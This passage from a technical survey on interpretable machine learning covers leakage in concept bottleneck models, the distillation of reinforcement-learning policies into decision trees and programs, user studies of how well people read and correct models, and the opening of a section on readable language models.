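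The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency requires the unnamed part of the model to hold all the information about the answer that is in the picture but not in the true concepts. Localisation requires each concept's contribution to the answer to stay in the value that a person changes when correcting that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that penalises wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value. This trains the label predictor to use corrected concepts.

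The main experiment used CUB with only 22 concepts. The leaky model, which had a side channel of 500 unnamed units, was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the independent model and gained more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, about as many as for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without the extra training term, only 2.01 were the same.

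These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents corrections from working. Espinosa Zarlenga goes further and argues that when concepts are incomplete, the claim that leakage makes models uninterpretable is unfalsifiable, because its proponents have no agreed measure of interpretability and leaky models do well on the usual proxies for it.

The usual substitutes, though, don't address the main objection. The two models gave their largest weights to nearly the same concepts, yet one was 26 points more accurate. Most of that difference must come from the 500 unnamed units, whose weights can each be small but together determine the answer. Debot and Marra's test from the previous section would measure this directly, by switching off the side channel and counting how many answers change. The objection can therefore be tested if it is stated as a claim about how many answers depend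 on unnamed information.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, it cannot fully explain the predictions of a model without leakage either. But the concepts in such a model do explain its answers, even the wrong ones. A model whose only concepts are black feathers and a black beak may call a raven a crow because it lacks the information to tell them apart, but its answer still depends only on those two concepts.

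### Corrections that make the answer worse

Later in 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote a paper showing that the two conditions for benign leakage are not enough. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as the resulting change in the model's average error:

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing,$$

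where $R_S$ is the average error after the corrections and $R_\varnothing$ the average error before any. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly.

Correcting a concept score to its true value can make the final answer wrong. Suppose the question is whether an animal has stripes. The stripes score is wrong for one picture in ten, and an unnamed unit switches on for exactly those pictures. The label predictor can learn to reverse the score whenever the unit is on, which makes it right every time. If a person then corrects a wrong score, the unit stays on, so the predictor reverses the corrected score and gets the answer wrong. Both conditions hold in this case. The true concept determines the answer, so the unit adds no information beyond it, and the score still supplies the information about stripes.

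Training with all concepts set to their true values would prevent this, because it would penalise the wrong answers. But a person checking a model with 50 concepts will probably correct only a few. In the knee formula from the previous section, narrowing has a weight of 0.6 and spurs a weight of 0.7. If the network rates narrowing one point too high and spurs one point too low, the errors nearly cancel, and the predicted grade is only 0.1 too low. A radiologist who corrects only the narrowing makes the grade 0.7 too low, while correcting both makes it exact. Partial corrections can therefore do harm even without leakage.

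Verghese and colleagues measured such harm on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 attributes. For each list, they trained models with side channels and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average error. Espinosa Zarlenga's training term prevented this increase, but in 91.2% of the orders the average error still rose above its starting value at some point.

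Their own remedy penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept makes its answer worse. If $\ell_S$ is the error on one picture after the concepts in $S$ have their true values, the penalty for then correcting concept $i$ is

$$\max\big(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big).$$

Training uses a random sample of these steps because 50 concepts have about $10^{15}$ possible subsets. Combined with the earlier term, the penalty reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and cut the largest rise in error from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on average. Accuracy stayed at about 78%.

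The harm was small even before the remedy, and an order counts as harmful even if the rise is slight. But these figures are averages over many pictures, so the harm in some individual cases may be larger. The lists that left out more relevant information also tended to produce more harm, and Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage most necessary in those cases.

### Where the two sides now differ

Critics and defenders of leakage both expect concept lists to be incomplete, and both want to know where the extra information is. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage is harmless, but want researchers to identify its source before crediting the concepts with the model's accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues suggest putting the extra information in a separate unnamed value, so that the named ones keep their meaning. Verghese and colleagues conclude that whether leakage is benign depends on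 every sequence of corrections a person might make, not only on the result when all the concepts are correct.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a leaky but accurate model is harder to oversee than a strict, less accurate one. Verghese and colleagues compared leaky models only with each other. A direct test would train both kinds on the same incomplete list of concepts, have experts correct a few concepts in whatever order they choose, and count how often a true correction turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the leaky model did no worse than the strict one, the objection that leakage undermines corrections would fail for models trained this way. A separate test of how well a reader can see why the model gave an answer would count how many answers change when the unnamed part is switched off.

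## Do decision trees and programs work as policies for harder control tasks?

A policy's mistakes change what the agent faces next, whereas a bottleneck that misidentifies a bird has no effect on the next photograph. Suppose a decision tree imitates a neural network that drives a car, and errs in 1% of the situations the network gets into. On 100 separate cases, it would make one mistake on average. But on a drive of 100 steps, one mistake can take the car to places where the network never went, which the tree has learned nothing about. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong too, about 37 of the 100 steps go wrong on average.

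A tree that has to avoid such mistakes may need many more questions than a classifier with similar inputs. Policies are also harder to read because the reason for an action can lie many steps ahead. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, but a leaf labelled "up" gives only the right action, not the reason for it. The rules in XCS included a predicted reward, whereas a tree that imitates a network usually contains only actions.

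### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that distils a neural network's policy into a decision tree. As in TREPAN, a trained network supplies the answers, but the tree also gets to act:

1. Train a neural network by reinforcement learning. This network is the teacher.
2. Let the teacher play, and record each state it reaches and the action it takes there.
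3. Draw training cases from these records, favouring states in which a wrong action would be costly.
4. Grow a decision tree on those cases with CART.
5. Let the tree play, and record the states it reaches together with the action the teacher would have taken in each.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the growing collection of records, and keep the best tree.

Step 5 deals with compounding mistakes, because the tree gets the teacher's advice about the very situations its own errors lead to. It comes from an earlier algorithm called DAgger. VIPER's own contribution is step 3. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward the teacher can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ the total if it first takes action $a$ and then continues as usual. VIPER draws each state with a probability proportional to

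$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is how much the worst possible action would cost. In a game of table tennis, suppose the ball is far away and the three possible moves are worth 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9. The weight is 0.1. When the ball is about to arrive, the moves might be worth 5.0, 4.0 and 3.0, which gives a weight of 2.0. VIPER draws the second state 20 times as often, so the tree spends its questions where they matter.

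Bastani and colleagues justify the idea with an exact result. If $\pi(s)$ is the action the tree takes, then

$$\text{teacher's reward} - \text{tree's reward} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(V(s_t) - Q(s_t, \pi(s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the states that the tree visits. The shortfall depends on what each wrong action costs, and not on how many there are. They illustrate this with a corridor in which the best policy walks left and turns off just before the end to collect the largest reward. An imitator that always goes left agrees with the best policy at every step but one, misses the turn and earns nothing. An imitator that always goes right disagrees at every step but the last, and finds a reward nearly as large at the other end. Fidelity, the standard measure for rules extracted from classifiers, would favour the imitator that earns nothing.

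The weighting made the trees much smaller on the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and the score is points won minus points lost. The table lists the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Pong score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

The last point took six times as many nodes. A tree with 769 nodes has 384 questions, too many to hold in mind, although choosing any one move takes at most 16 of them. The teacher played from the game's images, while the tree used seven numbers that Bastani and colleagues had extracted from those images to describe the ball and the player's own paddle.

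On other tasks, the simulator supplied the inputs directly. A tree with three nodes, one question and two leaves, was enough to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. The runner's joints need smoothly varying forces, and a tree needs many leaves to approximate these, as it did for the power plant.

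Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly so that a computer could check them. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a logic solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which a 31-node tree would miss the ball because the paddle swung back and forth. Adding one question at the top of the tree fixed the problem, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds. A different test, on Atari Pong, measured how far the inputs can change before the action does, and took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a comparable network, the same test took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and had not finished on the fifth after more than an hour.

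Later researchers questioned whether VIPER's trees are as small as they could be. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that they do not give the best available balance of size and performance. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues found that on the original Atari Pong, trees of a given size played about equally well with and without VIPER's weighting. The weighting may not have helped because their teacher gave only the probability of each action, so they had to use the logarithms of those probabilities in place of $Q$. They also allowed more complex tests at each node and limited the trees' size differently than VIPER does.

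### A program that drives a racing car

A program can express things that a tree cannot, such as sums over past observations. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for short programs to drive a car in a racing simulator. They first wrote an outline, called a sketch, that every program had to follow. The sketch let a program switch between several PID controllers, standard engineering tools that correct a quantity according to how far it is from a target, how far it has been recently, and how fast it is changing.

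The search also uses a neural teacher. It tries many ways to fill in the outline, adjusts the constants so that the program acts like the teacher, lets the program drive, and adds the situations it gets into to the list of cases on which the two should agree. One resulting program sets the accelerator to

$$3.97\,(g - r_t) + 0.01 \sum_{i=0}^{4} (g - r_{t-i}) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the current engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The target $g$ is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. Of the 29 sensor readings that the simulator supplied, this program uses two.

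The programs were slower than the networks, taking 62 seconds per lap instead of 54 on an easy track and 159 instead of 110 on a harder one. Without the sketch, the search found no program in twelve hours that could finish a lap on either track. Without if-statements, the best program for the easy track was only 0.04 seconds slower, so a single controller accounted for nearly all of its speed. Much of the programs' performance therefore came from the engineers who had invented that type of controller.

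The programs seemed to have one advantage in performance. They finished on four tracks that were not used in training, and the networks crashed on all four. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly, and trained new networks with a reward that gave half as much credit for speed.

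| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (all finished) |

The percentages cover only the networks that learned to complete their training track, 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and four of 15 on Aalborg. But most of those networks also generalised to new tracks, so the programs' form did not explain the difference. In a grid world called Karel, a small network given only sparse observations like the programs' scored perfectly on four of five tasks, even on grids much larger than those in training, while the programs did so on two. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to generalise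 better on tasks that require structures networks struggle to learn, such as a stack.

Verma and colleagues call their programs "compact and human-readable by construction". They did not test this on readers, and they argue that interpretability is hard to demonstrate by experiment. An engineer would immediately recognise the formula above as a PID controller, but a reader unfamiliar with PID controllers would see three unexplained constants.

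### Smaller trees for games and robots

Both methods above train a network and then look for a readable policy that behaves like it. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains the tree itself. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts the tree's questions and actions directly in response to reward, as it would a network's weights. Because people read the same tree that was trained, nothing is lost in a conversion. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), SYMPOL was consistently among the best readable methods on a set of control tasks, and earned much more reward than other trees on some. Its trees could have up to 255 nodes but averaged 50.5 after pruning.

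INTERPRETER, a 2024 method from Kohler and colleagues, still uses a neural teacher but allows more kinds of test in the tree. Each test in an ordinary tree compares one input with a fixed number. Checking whether a paddle is above a ball therefore takes many tests of their heights separately, which approximate the diagonal boundary between "above" and "below" with a staircase. INTERPRETER also allows tests on the difference between two inputs, so one test of paddle height minus ball height is enough. It then converts the tree into a Python program of nested if-statements.

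Programs of 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, and as few as 16 nodes were enough on Pong, Asterix and Space Invaders. Trees without the difference questions did much worse. The programs also matched their teachers on two simulated robots, half-cheetah and a swimmer, but failed to control Walker2d, which has to balance on two legs, and Hopper, which has to balance on one. A teacher can also be easy to match because it plays badly. On Seaquest, deep networks in a related study scored about 840, compared with about 20,000 for people.

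Kohler and colleagues argue that difference questions stay understandable because they can represent, for example, a distance along one axis. Many do, but the algorithm can subtract any input from any other. Their printed 32-node Seaquest program includes a question about a shark's vertical position minus a submarine's earlier horizontal position, a number with no obvious meaning. Another of their programs, which copies an expert's maize-fertilising rules with 100% accuracy, subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen.

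However, the programs are easy to edit. According to Seaquest's manual, players should rescue divers, but the game gives no immediate reward for it, so both the network and the program left collected divers underwater. Kohler and colleagues added two lines at the top of the program that make the submarine go up whenever a diver is present. The edited program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of games, up from 18.6%.

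Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, studied size and score together on a larger scale by distilling trained networks into about 40,000 smaller policies. These were weighted sums, ordinary trees, trees that test combinations of inputs, and very small neural networks. To compare them fairly, the researchers rewrote each one as plain Python with every calculation spelled out. They measured how long each program takes to choose an action, as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes, as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole program.

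No type of policy was best on every task. A small neural network gave the best balance of size and score on Lunar Lander, and a tree did on Pong. Lunar Lander policies could be made simpler, up to a point, without lowering their score, and only fairly simple policies solved Pong. Some relatively simple policies also reached the score of 3,000 needed to solve half-cheetah, but none reached the 2,000 needed on Seaquest. Seaquest has 180 inputs, while Pong has 20 and half-cheetah has 17. Across all the tasks, the number of inputs was the best predictor of how quickly a good policy could compute an action, and so of how readable it was by that measure.

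These results resemble those for tables, where readable models performed slightly worse on some tasks and much worse on others. Like counts of rules and conditions, though, time and bytes do not measure whether a question means anything to a reader.

### The opponent's paddle

The best evidence that reading a policy can be worthwhile comes from Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents SCoBots, agents that apply concept bottlenecks to games. An agent's first stage lists the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties. The second computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds, using functions that people chose. A small neural network learns to act on these relations, and VIPER distils it into a decision tree.

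One of these trees, trained on ordinary Pong, chose its moves by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The researchers found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights have a correlation of 99.6%. An agent that lines up with the opponent is therefore nearly always in line with the ball.

To test this, the researchers made the opponent in Pong invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, and so did those of ordinary deep networks. Nobody had noticed this reliance on seeing the opponent before, although Pong is one of the most familiar tests in the field. Saliency maps of the networks had not revealed it because they highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked like a sensible basis for playing.

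Reading the tree prompted the test of hiding the opponent, though that test would have exposed the flaw in the networks even if no readable agent had existed. The tree also made the repair simple. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, which could then play both versions of the game. It scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, close to the 17.2 it had scored with the opponent on the list. Kohler and colleagues found the same flaw in an INTERPRETER program, where one of six conditions used the opponent's height. They replaced it with the ball's height, and without retraining the program played as well as before. It also performed as well in a version where the opponent stops moving after each shot.

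In this comparison, the readable SCoBots did at least about as well across nine games as deep networks trained for the same number of frames, and slightly better on five. But the SCoBots received a list of objects, while the networks had to learn from pixels. People had also removed inputs they considered irrelevant and, on some games, added rewards. On Skiing, SCoBots with the extra rewards came close to human scores, while those without them did as badly as the networks.

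### Where the objects come from

For Atari games, the SCoBots and the INTERPRETER programs both used OCAtari, a tool that reads the objects' positions from the game's memory, so neither had to find the ball on the screen. The 2025 comparison of 40,000 policies used it too. A robot in a kitchen has no such memory to read from, so someone would have to train a network to detect the objects. The tree's inputs would then come from a network that people can't read, as the label predictor's inputs do in a concept bottleneck.

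Delfosse and colleagues simulated an imperfect detector by hiding 5% of objects and shifting the rest by a few pixels. On every game but Kangaroo, their agents learned policies about as good as without these errors. They ran this test on the neural version of the agents, so it does not show how well the trees would perform with such errors. They also report that replacing OCAtari with a detector trained without labels lowers performance. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) builds SCoBots with such a detector from the start.

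The choice of objects also determines what a policy can do and which mistakes it can make. If the list for Seaquest leaves out the oxygen gauge, no tree can learn to surface in time. A policy for Ms. Pac-Man needs the maze walls, which object detectors may treat as background. VIPER's 2018 tree could not make the mistake of depending on the opponent's paddle because the paddle was not among its seven inputs, though whoever chose those inputs probably didn't know they were preventing this.

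Relations between objects matter to the trees as much as the objects themselves. When Delfosse and colleagues removed relational features such as distances and speeds, the trees got worse on six games and the neural versions on only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, but a tree has to be given it. These trees are therefore small in large part because people defined useful features beforehand.

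### Policies that language models write

Language models can write policies as ordinary code, without a special language or a sketch. This helps because a restricted language can rule out good policies. For example, *DiPRL* (2026), which learns programs by reinforcement learning, may produce a readable but inferior program if the best strategy needs loops and its language has none. Loops can also make policies shorter. "For every shark within 20 pixels, move away" can be written as one loop in Python, but a decision tree needs separate questions for each shark.

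*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) traces the approach to *Code as Policies* (2023), in which a language model writes Python programs that control robots by combining ready-made movements with conditions. More recent methods improve the code by trial and error. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) and *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) combine language models with evolutionary search, which Holland's classifier systems also used. Language models are poor at guessing exact constants, so *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) has the model write the controller and a numerical search tune its constants.

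In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), a coding agent reads the simulator's source code, writes a policy, and revises it after seeing how it performs. The aim is to compete with reinforcement learning using far fewer trial runs. In Pong, for example, such an agent might notice from the code that the opponent follows the ball, and could state in its program whether it uses this. But the method needs the environment's source code, which is available for simulators but not for physical settings such as kitchens or roads.

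These policies also rely on perception that someone else provides. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model writes one Python program that several agents share in games where each is tempted to act selfishly. The program receives the full game state and helper functions for finding paths and aiming. A call to a path-finding function is easy to understand because its purpose is well known and a programmer can look up how it works. A call to a pedestrian detector would be just as short, but the network behind it would still be unreadable.

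Such code may still be hard for people to follow. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* calls these programs interpretable, unlike neural networks, based on their form. Kohler and colleagues complained in 2025 that some studies claim to have interpretable policies without trying to evaluate this. Names and comments in the code also need checking, since a function called `avoid_collision` may do something else, just as a concept bottleneck's score for "yellow belly" may depend on the bird's head.

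Long programs can be hard to read even when the code is clear. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling jobs, proves that deeper programs can be stronger policies but notes that people find large ones hard to understand. It therefore limits the depth to four, and demonstrates readability by having ChatGPT-4.1 explain a program. This explanation is post-hoc, and Kohler and colleagues warned in 2024 that a language model may base its explanation on information about the task rather than on the policy itself. A model trained on descriptions of how people play Pong could easily describe the 2024 agent as following the ball.

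## Can people predict and correct a model by reading it?

Most of the work described so far judges readability by counting things such as rules, leaves or bytes. Only tests with readers can show what people can do with a model of a given size, and these tests measure different abilities. A loan officer who reads the lender's rules may be able to predict the output for a new applicant, spot an error that would lead to the wrong decision for some applicant, or repair the model by changing a rule to improve its decisions.

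People can have one of these abilities without the others. An officer could apply the rule about short credit histories perfectly and never notice that it turns away students whose only bad trade was a bank's mistake. She would have to compare the rule with what she knows about lending to see the problem.

### Predicting the output

A model's format affects how well people can use it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared rules and trees with decision tables, which are grids that list a decision for each combination of conditions. People answered questions about a model most accurately, quickly and confidently when it was a decision table.

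In a 2011 study, people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when models were larger, although the link was weaker in parts of the study. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) contrasts this result with another 2011 experiment, by Allahyari and Lavesson, in which people rated larger models as more understandable. Ratings may partly reflect whether a model agrees with what the reader already believes, and a very short model can leave out factors the reader expects.

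In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 undergraduates used rules learned from credit card data to classify two cases. They took less than half as long with the paper's models, which can list several values in one condition, as with models from two older rule learners. But the paper's models were also smaller, so the time saved may be due to their size, their format, or both.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, separated different kinds of complexity. They handwrote rule sets about the food preferences and illnesses of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and varied one or two properties of the rules at a time. The table gives the estimated extra time for a correct answer, with a range across the two topics.

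| Addition to the rules | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9–1.9 seconds (not significant) |

People took about 24 seconds longer with five new concepts than with one, but only eight or nine seconds longer with ten lines than with two. They were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept's conditions each time than when a separate line defined it under a name. A name makes a rule shorter, but readers have to look up what it means. Radiologists already know what "bone spurs" are, so familiar concepts in a bottleneck may not cause this delay, but unfamiliar helper functions in a program probably do.

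None of these additions clearly reduced accuracy, perhaps because people took more time. The analysis covers only 367 of the 900 recruits. Lage and colleagues excluded nearly all the others for failing practice questions, partly to remove people who were rushing to get paid. The results therefore describe readers who could already use such rules.

Readers were slower and more often wrong when judging whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact about the alien changed than when predicting a recommendation. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change faces the same kind of question. A computer can answer it directly with a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would change the output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared counterfactual explanations with decision trees and several other kinds of explanation in a study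 with 286 people, and reported benefits from the counterfactuals.

People can be unable to follow even a simple formula. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some people had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one with eight. Only some could see the model's weights. The two models gave the same rounded prices for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

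In the first two experiments, people guessed each of the model's prices before seeing it. Those who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed best. Those who could see all eight weights guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. SupRB's rules for concrete also have eight weights each.

### Does the type of model matter?

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured how accurate models were and how well people understood them. The researchers recruited 168 people working in schools and 168 in real estate. The models predicted whether a student would fail or whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one random forest. Some people also saw an explanation of the forest from SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each input contributed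 to a prediction.

Participants predicted the output for one case and named the input that mattered most to the model overall. Their performance did not differ significantly between readable models and forests on either task, and they rated the readable models as more confusing. Bell and colleagues conclude that the type of model does not determine how well people understand it.

On the second task, trees misled many people into choosing the input at the top of the tree or at one of its ends. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, 30 chose one input, 24 chose another and 20 chose a third, although the instructions had told them which inputs mattered most. Of the 88 people who saw the forest with SHAP, 75 chose the same input.

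The study is weaker evidence about whether people can follow a model. Each person predicted only one case per model, with two possible answers. A teacher can often guess, without following any model, that a student with poor first-year grades will fail. Bell and colleagues say that people can know what a system does without knowing how it works. Knowing what it does may be enough to predict ordinary cases, but it might not be enough for an unusual student.

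Accuracy was also close, at 89% for the best opaque model and 88% for the best readable one in both domains. The gap was wider when Bell and colleagues counted only the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, as an office with few inspectors might. Boosted trees were correct on 85% of those houses, compared with 78% for the best readable model. But participants saw a forest instead of the boosted trees, and it scored 78%, the same as the readable tree.

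### Spotting an error

Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team also tested whether people notice when a model is badly wrong. Their linear model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment $700,000 higher with three bathrooms than with one. People who saw the model's weights had the information to work out why the price was too high, but they stayed closer to that price than people who saw no weights, so their own estimates were worse. The result held in the second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

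Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. For them, the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared, but there was no clear advantage either. The participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might have made better use of the weights.

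Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, set a task closer to checking a policy. They asked 62 people whether a specification would guarantee that a team of robots won a game of capture the flag. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually", with time limits, to ordinary conditions. Each contained 17 to 49 symbols. Each person judged 30 specifications, presented as formulas, indented English or decision trees. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan satisfying it could lose.

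On average, people were right 45% of the time about whether a specification was valid. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People tended to answer "valid", and they were usually wrong when a specification allowed the team to lose.

Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking for other plans once they found one that wins. Suppose a specification requires a robot to be at the flag at some time and at home at some time. A robot that starts at home and ends at the flag satisfies this without bringing the flag back, but a reader who first imagines the robot fetching the flag and bringing it home may miss that case.

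Presenting the logic in English did not make people significantly more accurate, though they preferred it. People who knew more about formal logic scored higher on average, but the 13 who rated themselves as familiar with it were as confident when wrong as when right. The length of a specification had no significant effect, although all the specifications were short compared with what a real robot would need.

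People may find it easier to check one run of a robot than every run that a specification allows. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study and found that its participants did better at judging whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. The comparison is rough because those participants had training in logic and only two answers to choose from, but the result fits the distinction between local and global readability. An auditor usually needs a global answer, which a computer can sometimes provide, as a solver did for VIPER's tree in simplified Pong.

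Researchers have often assumed that people can read formal specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed such specifications were interpretable, but none had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

### Repairing the model

None of these experiments let participants change a model. When people "corrected" the apartment prices, they adjusted only their own estimates, and the model would have made the same mistake on the next apartment.

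The evidence that people can repair a model by reading it comes from researchers who had built the system or knew it well. They fixed the Pong and Seaquest programs, for example, with only small edits. Editing the label-free bottleneck's weights corrected some answers but made others wrong, so even experts can cause new errors. A concept intervention corrects a concept for one picture but leaves the model unchanged, so it is not a repair in this sense.

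These examples show that some readable models are easy to edit once somebody knows what is wrong, but not that a newcomer could find the fault. To test that fairly, researchers would need to plant an error in a readable model, ask people who had not built it to find and fix the error, and then measure the model's performance on new cases. A second group would need to try the same repair on an opaque model with post-hoc explanations.

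### What people in a factory asked for

How small a model has to be also depends on who reads it. In *Assessing model requirements for explainable AI*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023) interviewed staff at the German company REHAU about a planned system that would use a learning classifier system to suggest settings for machines that make plastic parts. They held a pilot interview with the director responsible for factory automation, then four main interviews of about 45 minutes each.

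| Role | Main use of the rules | Acceptable number |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or team leader | Checking advice about the current situation | Any total, but at most about 4 matching at once |
| Process engineer | Studying the whole model to improve production | 15–20 for the plastic extruder |
| Data scientist | Testing and maintaining the model | 30–100 already counts as highly complex |

According to the interviews, operators want explanations of two or three sentences, without formulas, when they ask for them. Each rule should depend mainly on three or four inputs. Data scientists would accept an opaque model if it performed much better and passed thorough statistical tests. Process engineers need a readable model more, because they also hope to learn from it how to improve the machines.

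Heider (2025), in *How to design an LCS to create explainable AI models*, reduces these requirements to about 30 rules in total, or up to 100 for most purposes, with fewer than three applying at once. These limits are looser than the process engineers', but XCS usually still far exceeds them. SupRB met most of the requirements at the factory and predicted better than a wide selection of other models. Restricting how many rules could apply at once made its predictions significantly worse, though often by an amount Heider considers acceptable.

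The limits in the table are what four people said they or their colleagues would want. Two were former operators, and none was a current one. Staff largely confirmed that SupRB's readability increased their trust in it, but trust is weak evidence of understanding, since people answered questions about robot specifications confidently but wrongly. The requested models are also larger than those people have managed to use in experiments. Readers predicted outputs well from a formula with two weights and from sets of up to ten simple rules, whereas 20 SupRB rules like those for concrete would contain 500 numbers.

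## Can language models be built to be readable from the start?

The process engineers at REHAU would have accepted 15 to 20 rules for the plastic extruder. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and it can have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Nobody will read them all, so designers of readable language models mostly aim for local readability, which means that a person can find the part of the model behind one kind of output and follow how it works.

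### Too many weights, and units with several jobs

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token. Each position in the list is a channel, and the model's layers read the channels and add to them in turn. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. The layers between them consist of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the channels, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the channels in fixed proportions. In an ordinary (dense) model with 2,000 channels, a neuron has 2,000 input weights and 2,000 output weights, and almost none of them is zero. To work out why one neuron is active, a reader has to add up 2,000 products, and the channels depend on thousands of earlier neurons.

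Researchers came to doubt that each neuron stands for one thing after finding, for example, a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition. If a network has more features to represent than neurons, it can store each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons. This works because a space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. Each neuron is then part of several unrelated patterns.

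An early attempt to discourage this was Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed the curve that neurons apply to their sums. If $x_i$ is the sum for neuron $i$, its new output is

$$x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}},$$

where $j$ runs over all the neurons in the layer. Suppose a layer has four neurons with sums of 4, 1, 1 and 0. The outputs are about 3.6, 0.04, 0.04 and 0, so the strongest neuron keeps most of its value and the others almost vanish. If all four sums are 2, each output is only 0.5. A feature spread evenly over many neurons therefore comes out weak, which favours giving it a neuron of its own.

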